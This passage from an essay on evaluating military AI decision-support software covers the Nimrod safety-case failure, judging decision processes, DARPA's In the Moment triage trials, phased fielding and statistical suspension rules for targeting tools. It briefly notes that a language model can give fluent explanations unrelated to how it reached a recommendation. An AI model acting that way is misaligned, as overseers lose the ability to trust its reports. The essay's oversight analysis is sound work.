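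An assurance case can fail badly when the people writing it already believe its conclusion. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe, when the safety case was meant to test that assumption.

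A critic with access to the evidence and no stake in the sale could look for the weakest claim and try to disprove it. The Pentagon's operational test office would be a natural candidate, but it now has far fewer staff.

### Judging the decision instead of its result

Reviewers can also judge how the software and its users reached a decision, preferably before anyone knows the outcome. They could check whether the intelligence was recent, whether the staff considered a serious alternative, and whether the staff wrote down what would make them change the plan. This avoids blaming a good plan for bad luck, and it works even for decisions that come up only once in a war.

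Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make a similar argument, though not about war. They distinguish "small-world" problems, where people know the goals, the options and the possible consequences, from "large-world" problems, where some of these are unknown or unknowable. Asking whether users trust an AI as much as it deserves makes sense when someone can tell which of its answers were correct, but in large-world problems often nobody can.

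They suggest looking at three levels of a decision: which option to choose, how to choose, and what the goals and options are. Software that ranks strikes helps at the first level. If the question is whether more strikes will end the war, even the best ranking doesn't answer it, and a record of successful strikes won't show that it has gone unanswered.

Benk and Sokol acknowledge the objection that most people would find it absurd to call a decision successful when it ended in injury, even if the process was sound. They offer a conceptual argument and no experiment, so they have not shown that their approach leads to better decisions.

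A more serious problem for an army is that a process can look careful and still produce bad plans. Staff who have made up their minds can learn to write the alternative that the reviewer wants to see. A language model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its recommendation. Several people reviewed the building in Minab, and the process still failed. The army therefore has to check its standards for a good process against results, at least for decisions common enough that it can count how often they succeed. If plans that score well in review succeed no more often than the others, the reviewers are looking for the wrong things.

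### In the Moment

DARPA's In the Moment research programme investigates whether, when a decision has no correct answer, people are more willing to hand it to an AI that shares their priorities.

British researchers used its methods in triage trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. Triage means deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties. The researchers first measured how participants made these choices in desktop exercises and then in virtual reality. They looked at whether a medic would treat a victim before an attacker, for example, or favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable.

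An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched or conflicted with the participant's. Participants reviewed its decisions and said whether they would trust this "medic" enough to delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI, which separated their reaction to the decisions from their feelings about machines. But soldiers in a war would presumably know they were dealing with software, and might react differently. Dstl announced no results.

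Even a clear result would show only what makes people trust an AI enough to delegate to it, not that they should. A medic with poor judgement might delegate to an AI that shares it, and would be less likely to notice the AI's mistakes than someone who disagreed with it. Some preferences are also wrong to copy. The Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to decide who gets treated first, so an AI that matched a medic's preference for his own side could help him break the law.

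Still, the research addresses a gap, because a success rate can't determine whose priorities the software should follow when people disagree about what counts as a good outcome. The army has to choose those priorities openly, and it would be useful to know whether its medics would work with an AI that followed them.

### Starting small and knowing when to stop

An army that can't prove everything about an AI system before fielding it can limit the damage while it learns how the system performs. The guidebook recommends fielding AI in phases, perhaps with only some functions or users at first, and setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention.

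The software might begin by planning supply runs behind the lines, where a bad route wastes a few hours. It could then make recommendations for strikes against isolated equipment, at first hidden from staffs and later shown to a few of them. Choosing those few at random would also let evaluators measure how much the software helps by comparing those staffs with the rest.

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. A thousand good supply plans show whether the data links work, whether the logs are complete and whether officers correct mistakes, but not whether the software can tell a school from a barracks. Those successes may also make officers overconfident when the software recommends its first strike.

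Armed forces have to set the rule for suspending a tool before fielding it, because people who are used to a tool can nearly always explain its latest failure. For example, an army that expects supply plans to work 95% of the time might decide to suspend the software if four or more fail in any batch of 20.

| True success rate | Chance of suspension in one batch of 20 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 59% |
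| 70% | 89% |

The rule will usually suspend software with an 80% success rate within two or three batches, but over ten batches it also has about a 15% chance of suspending software that works as well as the army expected. A suspension should therefore start an investigation, not automatically end the programme. A separate rule should cover serious harm, so that one mistaken attack on a civilian building stops that use of the software at once, whatever its success rate.

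None of this works unless someone assesses the operations. An army can assess every supply run, since it takes a minute to record when the trucks arrived and whether the commander changed the plan. For strikes, it may have to assess a random sample. If it lacks the people even for that, Lewis's argument suggests it should slow the strikes down or stop expanding the software's role.

A stopping rule is also useless if the army can't do without the software. Once 20 people with Maven have replaced a cell of 2,000, as Scarlet Dragon suggested they could, a general who switches the software off loses most of his ability to choose targets. He will be very tempted to decide that the fourth failure didn't count. To follow its own rule, an army has to keep enough people in practice to choose targets without the software for a while.
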